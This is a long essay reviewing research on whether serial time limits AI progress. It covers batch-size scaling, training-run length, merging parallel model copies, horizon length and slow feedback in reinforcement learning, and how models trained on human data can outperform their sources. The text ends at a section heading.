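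*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that, in a test with 10.4 billion training tokens, raising the batch from 256,000 to 2 million tokens changed the best loss by no more than 0.004. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives the batch size at which a model needs 20% more data than the minimum. For Trinity Large, which was trained on 17 trillion tokens, that is about 38 million tokens. By the 2018 definition, which allows twice the minimum data, it would be about 190 million. Trinity Large's actual batch of 134 million lies between the two. The formula comes from a model of 302 million parameters, so applying it here is a very large extrapolation, but the comparison suggests that developers already use much of the parallelism available.

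Schaipp proposes a scaling law that splits the data term of the Chinchilla formula into two parts, one that shrinks with batch size and one that shrinks with the number of updates. Under this law, even an infinitely large batch wouldn't reduce the second part, so some of the loss can be removed only with more serial time. For a budget of a trillion tokens, the optimal batch under the fitted law is about 4 million tokens, which means about 240,000 updates. The fit isn't fully reliable, since on one collection of training runs it implied that a perfect model could predict text with almost no error.

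Reinforcement learning also benefits from large batches up to a limit. Li and colleagues, at the Chinese company Tencent, trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each problem. The model learned about equally well per attempt whether an update used 64 problems or 1,024, so the larger batch needed about one-sixteenth as many updates for the same learning. This no longer held at 2,048 and 4,096 problems.

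The result depends on the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Li and colleagues raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. When they doubled the batch without raising the learning rate, the model needed 67% more attempts to reach the same score. *Two Clocks* (2026) reports that models learn more slowly from larger batches of attempts, and that the critical batch shrinks as the learning rate rises. Its main experiments used eight updates per set of attempts, while Li and colleagues used one, which may explain part of the difference. Both studies concern tasks that a computer can score quickly. When scoring is slow, it adds a separate delay.

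### When the model has to reuse its text

Smaller batches, and therefore more updates, work better when a model trains on the same text repeatedly. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on a fixed set of a billion tokens, adjusting the batch size, the number of passes and other settings together. For the largest model, the best batch was 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens, which gave a loss of 2.977. A batch of 512 sequences, which is closer to common practice, gave 3.124.

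The model overfitted more with the large batch, probably because the noisier gradients of small batches make memorising harder. With the small batch, it kept improving for 20 passes over the text instead of 8. Reducing the batch size below 64 made the results worse again, because the extra updates led to more memorising.

Min extrapolated the results to a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion different tokens. Getting within 0.001 of the lowest possible loss would take about 214 passes through the data and 340 million updates. At an optimistic 2.1 seconds per update, the run would last 22.6 years, even though it would need only about 6,100 processors.

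That would be a striking case of serial time slowing AI progress, but as Min stresses, the illustration goes far beyond the experiments. It also assumes that the developer insists on nearly all the possible improvement. A developer with a deadline could stop earlier or use a larger batch. In the experiments, a large batch on 64 processors gave the best loss after a short run, but a small batch on 16 processors did best once the deadline was about four times as long.

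Better methods can recover some of the lost parallelism. When Min combined three changes, including rearranging the documents into new sequences on every pass, the best loss with a batch of 512 fell from 3.124 to 3.030. That closed nearly two-thirds of the gap to the original small-batch result, although the same changes also improved that result, to 2.946. The shortage of data therefore increases serial time, but how much depends on techniques that researchers have only recently begun to tune.

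### How long a training run can last

Few developers would wait years for one model when a later start would give them better machines. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a formula at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. A developer wants to finish by a date T and buys hardware at the start, time t. If hardware improves at a continuous rate g a year, the total computation per dollar is proportional to:

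e^(gt) × (T − t)

Starting later raises the first factor and lowers the second. The product is largest when T − t = 1/g, so the best run gets shorter as technology improves faster. With g = 0.281 for hardware alone, the limit on run length is about 3.6 years. Adding software improvements, at a rate of 0.541, reduces it to 1.2 years, and then adding growing budgets reduces it to 6.5 months. In May 2026 Epoch added the case of a developer who keeps buying newer hardware during the run, for whom the limit is 10.2 months.

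*Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, written in a 2023 mentoring programme with Epoch, tested the argument on 95 past runs. The longest, in 2019, lasted six months. That exceeded the tightest limit, which a newer estimate of software progress had lowered to 5.4 months, but was within the others.

The evidence gave less support to the reasoning behind the limits. On average, developers trained on chips that were 2.54 years old, which gave them about half the computation per dollar that the best available chips would have. Longer runs also got much more computation per dollar, so most developers could have gained by training for longer. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, said that they and others didn't plan around future hardware because its arrival was too hard to predict. New chips also appear only every year or two, so delaying a run by a few weeks usually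 brings no benefit. The post concludes that about six months is a plausible, rough limit for runs before 2030.

This kind of limit hardly constrains ordinary pre-training. At 2.1 seconds per update, a run could make nearly 13 million updates in 10.2 months. The earlier example needs only 200,000 at its critical batch. At Min's update time for a 70-billion-parameter model, those would take less than five days on roughly 10,000 processors. The limit matters only when a run needs far more updates, as in Min's repeated-data example.

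### How fast each update can go

If the number of updates can't fall much further, a developer can try to make each one faster by splitting the calculations inside one copy of the model across processors, a method called model parallelism. But a language model works through its layers in order, as Bergsma and colleagues note, and the processors lose time sending each other intermediate results.

Min simulated these delays for a common type of AI chip. For the 70-billion-parameter model, using eight times as many processors per copy made training 3.75 times as fast, and adding more gave no further speed-up. The 22.6-year run would still take about six years. These are projections, so actual systems could do better or worse, and faster chips or connections would change the limit.

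Data parallelism requires the copies to exchange a lot of data. A gradient contains one number for each parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model produces 70 billion numbers at every update, and all the copies must share them before any can continue. This is practical inside one data centre with very fast connections, but much harder between data centres in different cities. Copies that could train separately for longer and share their changes only occasionally would avoid much of the delay. This would also be a step towards pooling truly separate experiences.

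### Can separate experiences become one model?

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued in talks and interviews since 2023 that digital minds have a great advantage over biological ones at learning in parallel. Identical copies of a neural network can each study something different, then share the changes to their weights directly, so that all of them have what any of them learned. People can pass on what they know only slowly, through words and demonstrations, because no two brains have the same wiring.

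Hinton is plainly right about training, because data parallelism already shares what the copies learn at every update. Thousands of copies read different text, and a few seconds later they all benefit from it. The copies don't diverge, because each reads only a small share of one batch before they average their gradients. Sharing what they learn is harder when copies spend hours or months on different things.

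Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, discussed that case with commenters on his post *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), about how long it might take to train a future AI that learns the way a brain does. One commenter replied that the speed of a single copy hardly matters when many can run at once. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, trained in a few hours because hundreds or thousands of copies played in parallel.

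Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which someone makes ten copies of a model that resembles an eight-year-old's brain. Each copy spends an hour on a different activity. One reads about trucks, another watches a baking programme, and a third builds a sandcastle in virtual reality. Byrnes asked whether someone could then combine everything the ten copies learned into one model that is no worse than if it had done all ten activities in turn.

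Byrnes expected a machine-learning engineer to say that parallel experience would obviously speed up learning, and a biologist to say that it wouldn't. His own view was in between. Some lessons have to come in order, such as multiplication before exponentiation. But he was cautiously optimistic that parallel experience could help if the subjects differed enough and the copies merged often. He didn't know whether it would cut 30 years of learning to 15, 5 or 2.

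The commenter thought the biologist's answer begged the question. Animals can't split and merge, he argued, so we can't infer from their never doing it whether their way of learning would allow it. He also asked what a learner could lose from more experience, since someone at the entrance to a deadly maze would be glad to watch as many people as possible go through first. As evidence that learning needn't be very serial, he cited an image model that trained on its whole dataset at every update and needed 3,000 updates instead of 117,000.

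Another commenter, however, noted that the brain seems to learn quickly from one experience at a time, without averaging over a large batch. If a future AI learned like that, measurements of the critical batch in today's models might not apply to it. It would get more from each experience, but nobody knows how well it would combine the experiences of many copies.

### Training apart and merging later

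The closest tests of Byrnes's question use DiLoCo, a method for training copies of one model on several groups of machines with little communication between the groups. The copies start with the same weights, and each makes many ordinary updates on its own data. At intervals, the groups average the changes their copies have made, use the average to update a shared model, and start again from that model.

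Douillard and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. In their main experiment, eight groups of machines synchronised once every 500 updates and did as well as a version that synchronised after every update. The method still worked when each group trained on a different kind of text, which makes it a limited version of Byrnes's trucks-and-baking example.

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) then fitted scaling laws to DiLoCo. The laws predicted that in many settings DiLoCo would reach a lower loss than ordinary data parallelism with the same number of tokens. Larger runs confirmed this, with less than a hundredth of the communication. So copies can learn separately for a while and then combine what they learned without a loss of ability.

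Min, however, used DiLoCo to try to get the benefits of small batches while keeping many machines busy on repeated text, and found no clear or consistent improvement. DiLoCo also works by merging the copies before they differ too much, and all of them are still learning the same task, predicting text.

Merging after a longer separation gives more mixed results. In *Model soups* (2022), Wortsman and colleagues averaged the weights of image models that had started from the same weights and trained further with different settings. The averaged model was often better than any of the individual models. In *Branch-Train-Merge* (2022), Li, Gururangan and colleagues trained copies of a language model to specialise in different fields, such as law or science. They could average the specialists into a single model, or keep them separate and combine their predictions.

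The common starting point is important because two networks can do the same thing with quite different weights, and averaging those weights would produce a network that doesn't work. Even with related models, Yadav and colleagues found in *TIES-Merging* (2023) that performance could drop sharply when they merged several trained for different tasks. One cause was that the models had changed the same parameter in opposite directions, so the changes partly cancelled out. Yadav and colleagues reduced this interference by choosing one direction for each parameter before averaging.

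Instead of averaging weights, developers can train one model on records of what all the copies saw and did, or train one model to imitate the others, as Kim and colleagues did with their group of eight. Neither method requires the copies to have similar weights, but both add a round of training, so it takes longer to share what the copies learned.

### What deployed copies learn from use

Most deployed language models do not change their weights while people use them. A copy that works on a company's accounts for an afternoon can use what it has found as long as the material fits in its context, the text it can take into account at one time. Some products also save notes that copies can read in later sessions, but the notes don't change the model's weights, and copies working for other customers don't benefit from them.

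Developers train later models on some of the experience gathered from use, including conversations, where users' terms allow it, and signals such as whether a user accepted an answer. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes a fast version of this at Cursor, which makes a code editor. Cursor's model suggests the next edit while a programmer types. The company trained it on which suggestions people accepted and released new versions several times a day, so one programmer's reactions soon affected the suggestions that others saw. The task suits this approach unusually well because programmers respond to each suggestion within seconds and the model makes vast numbers of them.

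Dwarkesh Patel regards the lack of learning on the job as a major obstacle. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he argued that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, notice their mistakes and improve over months, whereas a language model stays about as good as it was on its first day. He also argued that if researchers solved this problem, copies of a model could learn every job in the economy at the same time and pool their lessons. In his view, such a model might quickly become superintelligent in practice, even without further improvement in the algorithm.

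Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, discussed the idea with Patel in a November 2025 interview. He compared a future superintelligence to a very bright and eager 15-year-old, who knows little at first but can go out and learn to be a programmer or a doctor. On this view, much of the learning would happen after release, through trial and error. When Patel asked whether pooling what all the copies learned would cause an intelligence explosion, Sutskever said that rapid economic growth was likely. He was less sure how rapid, since the world is large and parts of it move slowly.

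Patel's scenario most directly challenges the claim that copies add work without adding much to one model's ability, because people would not have to write down the copies' experience. Much of that experience would overlap, though, and the critical batch shows how quickly similar examples lose value. Experience from very different jobs would overlap less, but it would also make the copies differ more, which makes merging unreliable. DiLoCo averaged its copies every 500 updates. Nobody has shown that copies could spend months learning different professions and then merge into one model that keeps all of their skills. Training a new model on their pooled records looks more practical for now, though it would combine the lessons with each new version rather than immediately.

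## Whether learning long tasks takes as long as the tasks

A thousand copies of a model can attempt a task at the same time, but training can't use an attempt until it has been scored. A computer can score a short maths problem in under a second, while finding out whether a new drug or a business plan works may take years. If a model has to practise long tasks to become good at them, and has to wait for the results of each round, its ability would grow at the pace of the tasks, however many copies the developer ran. More hardware or text wouldn't obviously remove this limit.

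### Horizon length

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a version of this idea into a well-known forecast. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that could speed up economic growth about tenfold. For a model resembling today's neural networks, she used this formula:

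training computation = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs per second of its own experience. K·P^α is the number of useful learning signals that a model with P parameters needs. H is the horizon length, the seconds of experience it takes to get one signal. In a guide to the forecast, Epoch AI describes horizon length as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the system has made it better or worse. One token is enough for predicting text, but running a company might require years of data, because a slightly better way of making decisions may not affect profits sooner.

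H multiplies the whole estimate. One of Cotra's examples is a small model that learns to pick up any new video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed about 3 billion parameters, 10^11 operations per second and a horizon of one hour, since people need hours to get good at a new game. With her values for K (1,700) and α (0.8):

1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^10 signals

6.5 × 10^10 × 3,600 × 10^11 ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations

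Cotra estimated the cost at about $200 million. At the same price per operation, it would be about $65,000 with a one-second horizon and about $2 trillion with a one-year horizon. Her median estimates for transformative AI ranged from about 10^31 operations with short horizons to about 10^38 with long ones. She called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

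Her main reason for taking long horizons seriously was that transformative AI would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution seems to have selected for that ability over many generations, each lasting months or years. Telling which of two models learns better might therefore also take months or years of experience.

The seconds in Cotra's formula are "subjective", meaning they measure the model's experience at roughly human speed. A computer can run through them much faster. Cotra imagined a model spending several subjective years, perhaps a few hours of real time, on a theorem or a novel before a person judges the result. A long horizon therefore mainly requires more computation. It also takes more calendar time if the model has to keep pace with people or outside events.

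Cotra also gave reasons horizons might be shorter than they look. People can reward behaviour that they expect to bring benefits later, as adults do when they praise a child for doing homework. A long decision may consist of many short reasoning steps, which a model can practise separately. Some skills also carry over from small problems to large ones, as the rules of addition do.

The long-range part of a task may also be simple. In Cotra's toy example, an agent has to learn to control a complicated body and then earns a reward for walking left for 10,000 steps. Moving at all is hard to learn but gives quick feedback, while "keep going left" gives slow feedback but is easy to learn. If N units of learning have a horizon of 1 and M units have a horizon of 10,000, the average horizon is:

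(N + 10,000 × M) / (N + M)

With a million units of the first kind and 100 of the second, the average is only about 2. Similarly, by Cotra's figures, OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota 2 learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, though a game lasts about 20 minutes. It was so good at fast combat that mediocre strategy was enough to win.

Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved her forecast earlier, partly because short-horizon training looked more promising. Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* then examined whether horizon length could predict the cost of training and concluded, weakly by its author's own account, that nobody could use it that way in practice.

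One problem is that a task's horizon is hard to measure. Running a company nominally has a horizon up to eight orders of magnitude longer than balancing a pole on your hand, but people learning to run one probably get much of their feedback far sooner than that. Nobody knows how to split the job into shorter parts or how much weight to give each. Such estimates also depend on scaling experiments, in which even expert teams have made mistakes.

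The other problem is that developers can avoid much of the long-horizon training. They can use a curriculum, which starts with easy versions of a task and gradually makes them harder, or transfer, which trains the model on a different task whose skills carry over. Language models already learn this way, since their horizon is one token throughout pre-training and gets longer only afterwards. The post doesn't dismiss the idea entirely, because theory suggests that RL on longer tasks gives noisier gradients and needs proportionally more attempts. But multiplying all of the training by the full length of the task would overstate the amount of training needed.

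### A million scores

*The FIL Hypothesis* (Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) measures the feedback delay in calendar time. In a "feedback information loop" (FIL), the model produces an answer, something checks it, and the training method uses the result. The paper counts only the checking time as the delay, because better algorithms and hardware can shorten the other two stages.

They calculate how many checks a project can fit in:

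M = kB/τ

The number of checks a project can run depends on the time available, how long each check takes and how many can run in parallel. If each candidate answer has a probability p of being good enough, the chance of finding at least one in M checks is 1 − (1 − p)^M. If one candidate in a thousand works, a project with time for a thousand checks has a 63% chance of success. A laboratory that runs one week-long check at a time can complete 52 in a year, which gives it about a 5% chance.

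Rozanov and colleagues take a million checks as a low estimate of what it takes to learn a skill to a superhuman level. The Go program AlphaGo Zero learned from about 4.9 million games, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from about 5 million problems. Their table gives the total waiting time, of which these are a few rows:

| Delay per check | A million checks | A thousand checks |
|---|---|---|
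| 1 second | 12 days | 17 minutes |
| 1 hour | 114 years | 42 days |
| 1 day | 2,738 years | 2.7 years |
| 1 month | 83,136 years | 82 years |

These figures assume that the checks happen one after another, which is k = 1 in the formula. But the millions in the examples are games and problems, and a developer can run many of those at once. Suppose that 10,000 copies each make an attempt and that all the scores go into a single update:

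1,000,000 scores ÷ 10,000 per update = 100 updates

100 updates × 1 hour ≈ 4 days

100 updates × 1 month ≈ 8.3 years

For hour-long checks, the 114 years become four days, so the objection nearly disappears. For month-long checks, the 83,000 years become eight, which is still far too long for companies that release new models every few months. Using 100,000 copies would cut the wait to ten months, but the model would get only ten updates. A batch that large could also be well past the critical batch size, in which case most of the extra attempts would add little. Parallel copies can supply any number of scores, but if each round of learning has to wait for the one before, there can be at most B/τ rounds.

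A developer can get around part of this by starting new attempts before the old scores arrive. In their talk *Scaling to Long Horizons* (2026), Ross Taylor and Chengxi Taylor, who run the RL company General Reasoning, explain that training can continue while other attempts are still running, so each score applies to a slightly older version of the model. In their experience, training normally works with scores up to eight updates out of date.

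If the same were true with month-long delays, the developer could update the model about every four days. The 100 updates would then take a little over 13 months instead of more than eight years, with about 80,000 attempts in progress at any time. This estimate is optimistic because the limit of eight comes from one company's experience with much shorter tasks. Taylor and Taylor expect that attempts lasting weeks would force training to stop and wait. Even in the optimistic case, doubling the delay would double the total time.

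Learning from fewer examples would help more. Rozanov and colleagues mention a model that reached a high standard in competition mathematics by going through only 817 training examples 15 times. They count this as more than 12,000 training steps and argue that the wait would still be too long if every step needed a slow check. That seems too pessimistic, because a model can study a worked solution 15 times after somebody has checked it once. If each of the 817 examples took a month to check, a developer could check them all in parallel and finish in a month.

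Simulation can also replace some of the waiting, though Rozanov and colleagues doubt that it solves the problem. A simulator that learns from data needs real results, which arrive just as slowly. Models that do well in a simulator also often fail in the real world because the simulator gets some things wrong. These objections are strongest where nobody understands the process well, which is often why the experiment is necessary.

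### The GPU-kernel experiment

Rozanov and colleagues tested their hypothesis on GPU kernels, small programs that perform a particular calculation on a graphics chip. For each of 100 problems from a benchmark called KernelBench, a model had to write a kernel that gave the right answer, ideally faster than the standard version. Compiling, running and timing a kernel takes about 2 to 30 minutes.

The study compared two ways of prompting the models. In both, the model wrote a kernel, received the results and tried again. The second method added advice from human experts, who had split the goal into stages: the kernel should compile, run without errors, give the correct answer, match the standard version's speed and then double it. The prompt identified the stage the model had failed and included an instruction to concentrate on it.

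The staged prompts helped most with the early stages. The share of kernels that compiled rose from 38% to 69% for Mistral's Devstral. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the highest share of correct answers, at 33%, up from 21% without the staged prompts. The kernels' speed barely improved. The two smallest models gained little or nothing, and one of them fell from 5% correct answers to 2%.

The experiment can't show how learning changes as delays grow to months, because Rozanov and colleagues trained no models and both methods had the same delay of a few minutes. They acknowledge that this delay was far shorter than the hours or weeks they are concerned about, and say only that the result is consistent with their hypothesis. A direct test would train otherwise identical models with different delays and compare what they learned.

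One side experiment is encouraging for fast learning. A general-purpose model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote correct kernels for 2% of the problems, or 12% with the staged prompts. A related model with further training on code managed 22% without the prompts and 23% with them. The coding model may differ in other ways, but its extra training helped more than the expert advice in the prompts. This would be expected if skills from ordinary programming carried over to a task with slower feedback.

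### Slow work and slow results

"A one-month task" can mean a month of work or a month of waiting. A programmer might need 160 working hours to write a large program that automatic tests can check in minutes. A model that worked 50 times as fast would write the program and get its test results in a little over three hours. A researcher might plan a drug trial in a few days and then wait months to see whether patients improve, and faster thinking would shorten only the planning.

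Models don't always work faster than people, though. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord guesses that OpenAI's o3 might write a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour and a half. At 100 tokens a second, that would take nearly three hours.

The number of tokens needed for a given result has been falling. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that one model needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to solve roughly 27% of a set of very hard maths problems. By December, a newer model needed about 5 million. Developers can therefore shorten the time a model spends working by improving the model, but they can't shorten the wait for slow results this way.

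When the results of a long task have already been recorded, a model doesn't always have to wait for them. General Reasoning built a test called KellyBench, in which a model bets on a year of football matches in England's Premier League. The simulation uses historical data, so the model can get through the season in much less than a year. This works because a small bet doesn't change the match. The same method can't be used for a trial of a drug that no patient has taken, because there are no results to replay.

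Even so, fast feedback doesn't guarantee skill. Every leading model that Taylor and Taylor tested lost money on average. They blame this partly on training that concentrates on coding and other tasks with clear procedures and includes too few open-ended problems.

Copies that do AI research could write the code and analyse the results quickly, but they would still have to wait for training runs. Rozanov and colleagues estimate that checking a new recipe for training a language model takes from less than a day to several months, because someone has to train a model with it.

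### Why longer tasks haven't obviously slowed training

In 2026, Patel asked why AI progress hadn't slowed and gave two reasons for having expected a slowdown. One was that if each attempt gets a single score at the end, RL provides less feedback for the same computation as attempts grow longer. The other was that developers had already greatly increased the computation used for RL between GPT-4 and the reasoning models o1 and o3, and couldn't do so again right away.

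Ord's article puts numbers on the first reason. In pre-training, the model can learn something from every token. Ord estimates that each token provides at most 16 bits of information early on and about 3 bits later, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. In RL with pass-or-fail scoring, the whole attempt provides at most one bit. If p is the model's chance of success, the score provides:

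−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

The pass-or-fail result of an attempt carries 1 bit of information when the model succeeds half the time, about 0.47 bits when it succeeds 10% of the time and about 0.08 bits when it succeeds 1% of the time. With a million tokens per attempt, RL therefore provides around a millionth as much information per token as pre-training. Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman's point that a model training on month-long projects would gain only one bit a month.

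Ord stresses that these are upper limits. A bit that shows whether a plan worked may also be worth far more than the exact wording of a stranger's comment online. Newman's remark applies to a single copy. Ten thousand copies could provide up to 10,000 bits a month, though at 10,000 times the cost. Ord is mainly worried about breadth, because he expects RL to make models very good at the tasks they practise but to improve them less elsewhere than pre-training did.

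If skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones, models don't need many bits from the long ones. The blogger Sean Goedecke gives a possible example in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, his answer to Patel. He recalls an experiment with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that can take hundreds of moves. The models could carry out any short stretch of the solution but gave up when they saw how long the whole thing would be. Goedecke suspects that training on longer attempts has since made models more persistent. Persistence is useful in almost any long task, so a model might not have to learn it separately for each one.

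Transfer has limits. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, pointed out that a whole industry builds practice environments for particular skills, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. Developers would have less reason to pay for these if skills transferred easily between kinds of work. But companies may find it worthwhile to train a profitable skill directly even when some of it would have carried over from other work, so the spending is only indirect evidence of those limits.

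Small gains in reliability can also make a big difference to long tasks. Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is p^n, and the model succeeds half the time on tasks of this length:

| Success at each step | Steps in a task that succeeds half the time |
|---|---|
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

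Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets a model complete tasks ten times as long, even though the improvement at each step would be hard to notice. Developers could make much of this improvement with short tasks. A model that gets 99.9% of steps right passes a 10-step task 99% of the time, so scoring one attempt provides only about 0.08 bits of information. A 693-step task, which the model passes about half the time, provides a full bit. But 69 of the short tasks take about as many steps as the long one, and together they provide up to 5.6 bits. Under these assumptions, short tasks are the better use of computation even when the model nearly always passes them.

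In real tasks, models can notice and undo mistakes, which makes long tasks easier than the calculation implies. But long projects also involve decisions that short ones never require, such as dropping a plan after three weeks of work. Practice on 10-step tasks would not teach a model to make such decisions well.

Developers can also score an attempt before it ends. The stages in the kernel experiment could serve as partial scores, since a kernel that compiles but gives wrong answers is closer to success than one that doesn't compile. Taylor and Taylor describe a more general method, in which a second model, called a critic, estimates how well an unfinished attempt is likely to turn out. Developers can use that estimate in training immediately instead of waiting for the final result.

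This reduces the delay only to the extent that the critic is accurate. Any systematic mistake in its estimates goes into the model's training, and the critic must also learn from final results, which are plentiful and quick to get in software. For a drug that takes years to test, there would be few results, and the developer would discover the critic's mistakes late. Early scoring is therefore a good explanation for fast progress in programming, but not a reason to expect the same in medicine.

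More computation is probably part of the answer too. Epoch's estimates, cited by Ord, have effective computation growing about twelvefold a year. Ord's RL article gave an estimate that the length of software tasks models can complete was doubling every seven months. Anthropic has since put the doubling time at about four months, which is eightfold growth a year. So even if the computation needed for training rose in proportion to the length of the task, twelvefold growth would cover it, though it would leave little for other improvements. Cotra's multipliers also look less daunting at this rate. An hour-long horizon takes 3,600 times as much computation as a one-second horizon, and growth would cover that in a little over three years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's forecast underestimated how fast effective computation would grow.

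Goedecke adds that developers may waste less of their computation than before. He repeats a story that GPT-4's first training run added up many small numbers with too little precision, which can spoil the result. Fixing such a mistake could help as much as adding a lot of hardware. He also doubts that anyone can tell whether progress has slowed, because people find it hard to judge a model about as capable as they are. This objection is weaker against tests with definite answers, though it may hold for casual impressions.

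Ord's other estimate, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, is much less encouraging about how much more computation helps. He finds that matching the benefit of letting a finished model do 100 times as much thinking typically takes 10,000 times as much RL training. Developers could make such increases at first because they started from very little RL, but he expects further ones to become impractical soon. Most later gains would then have to come from models writing more tokens for each task, which makes every use more expensive.

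The figure depends on a chart that OpenAI published with o1. As Epoch AI describes it, 100 times as much thinking raised the score on a maths exam from about 20% to about 80%, while 100 times as much RL raised it from about 33% to about 66%. At 33 points per hundredfold increase, a gain of 60 points would take about 4,000 times as much RL. Ord gets 10,000 by treating the RL line as half as steep as the thinking line. The estimate is broadly consistent with results from o3 and GPT-5. But OpenAI removed the numbers from the chart's computation axis, and Epoch AI thinks there are too few data points for strong conclusions. Epoch AI does agree that much of the benefit of RL comes from teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning.

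Published experiments support some of Ord's pessimism. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits a model's score to an S-shaped curve that eventually levels off as RL computation increases. A curve fitted to only the early stages of a 100,000 GPU-hour run predicted its outcome. In tests on mathematics, *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that larger models learned more from the same amount of RL computation, but that this advantage shrank at the largest sizes. At first, a model with 32 billion parameters did better than one with 72 billion, because the smaller model got more updates from the same computation.

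But the curve doesn't always flatten at the same level. The first of these studies found that different training methods levelled off at different scores, and Epoch AI notes that the better method improved more than twice as steeply as a common alternative. The study's curves also apply to a fixed model and fixed training data. Developers keep changing the method, the model and the data, so a plateau in one experiment doesn't set a limit for the next model. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size and batch size also grow predictably with computation, although its experiments trained a video-game agent rather than a language model. All these curves measure the effect of more computation, so they don't show what happens when feedback takes longer to arrive.

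Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that when results are easy to check, models can complete programming tasks about 20 times as long as those in the test suite run by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. The author had expected about four times. Developers may have trained models more on such tasks because they are easy to score, or the models may do better because they can check their own work. Either way, fast progress in software is a poor guide to progress in fields where it takes months to find out whether an answer was right.

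## Whether models trained on human data can surpass humans

Researchers have found three ways for a model to surpass the people who produced its training data. It can average out the mistakes of many people, combine knowledge that no single person has, or learn from scored attempts instead of human examples. Learning from scored attempts has taken models furthest past human level, but only on tasks where the attempts could be scored correctly.

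### Averaging out mistakes

Chess makes a good test because players have numerical ratings. For *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained language models with 50 million parameters to predict the next move in written records of online games. The models received the moves and result of each game, but no board, rules or ratings. Separate models learned only from players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500. The team worked out each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

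The models limited to 1,000 and 1,300 reached ratings of roughly 1,450 to 1,500, well above the best players in their data. They managed this only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how much chance there is in a model's choices. Suppose ten players face the same position. Six find the best move, and the other four each make a different mistake. A model that imitates the group perfectly gives the best move a probability of 60% and each mistake 10%. If it picks moves with those odds, it plays like an average member of the group. A temperature of τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and then rescales them all to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the best move's probability becomes:

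0.6² / (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²) = 0.36 / 0.40 = 90%

At 0.001, the team's lowest setting, the model would play the best move almost every time. This works like a majority vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues proved that without lowering the setting, a model that imitates a group whose members contribute equally can never beat the best member, because its result is only the average of theirs.

Voting works if people make different mistakes. If six of the ten players had made the same mistake, the model would have repeated it every time at a low temperature. That may be why the model limited to 1,500 failed to beat the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues found that players in its training games varied their moves in common positions less than weaker players did. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a 1,500 player who makes random slips, but that the gap between 1,500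 and 2,000 involves more than random slips. They also warn that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. Averaging probably helps least at the frontier of a field, where experts tend to miss the same things.

### Combining what different people know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied how models combine knowledge, using a world of fictional people, places and organisations. Simulated experts wrote paragraphs about this world, so the researchers knew exactly what each expert got right. In one test, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on enough experts still answered almost every question correctly, as long as the experts wrote mostly about what they knew. Real people do this to some extent. For example, lawyers write more about law than about medicine.

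A harder test used questions that no single expert could answer. For example, a question might ask where a company's founder was born when one expert knew who the founder was and another knew the founder's birthplace. The team trained a model with a billion parameters on six million paragraphs of single facts and 80,000 two-step facts for which one expert knew both halves. The team included the two-step facts to show the model what such questions looked like.

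The model learned the single facts almost perfectly but could not reliably combine them. It answered only 34% of the questions that needed knowledge from two experts, while simple guessing rules scored 20%. When it reasoned in steps, writing down the intermediate answer first, such as the founder's name, it got more than 60% right.

This route clearly takes a model past any one person, since nobody is an expert in everything. It is less clear that it takes a model past a research institute, where specialists can combine their knowledge by talking to each other. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework also leaves out the discovery of skills that nobody has yet.

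Human records can contain patterns that their writers didn't understand. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of Tycho Brahe, the sixteenth-century astronomer who recorded the positions of Mars but never worked out the laws behind them. Because the planet's motion determined the positions he recorded, training a model to predict the next entry in his journal would favour whatever parts of the model could work out how planets move, even though Brahe couldn't.

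This shows that predicting human records doesn't in principle limit a model to human understanding, but current methods may not find the pattern. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that language models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies have failed to apply Newton's mechanics. A model can predict many positions using rough rules of thumb without finding the simple law that covers them all.

### Learning from scored attempts

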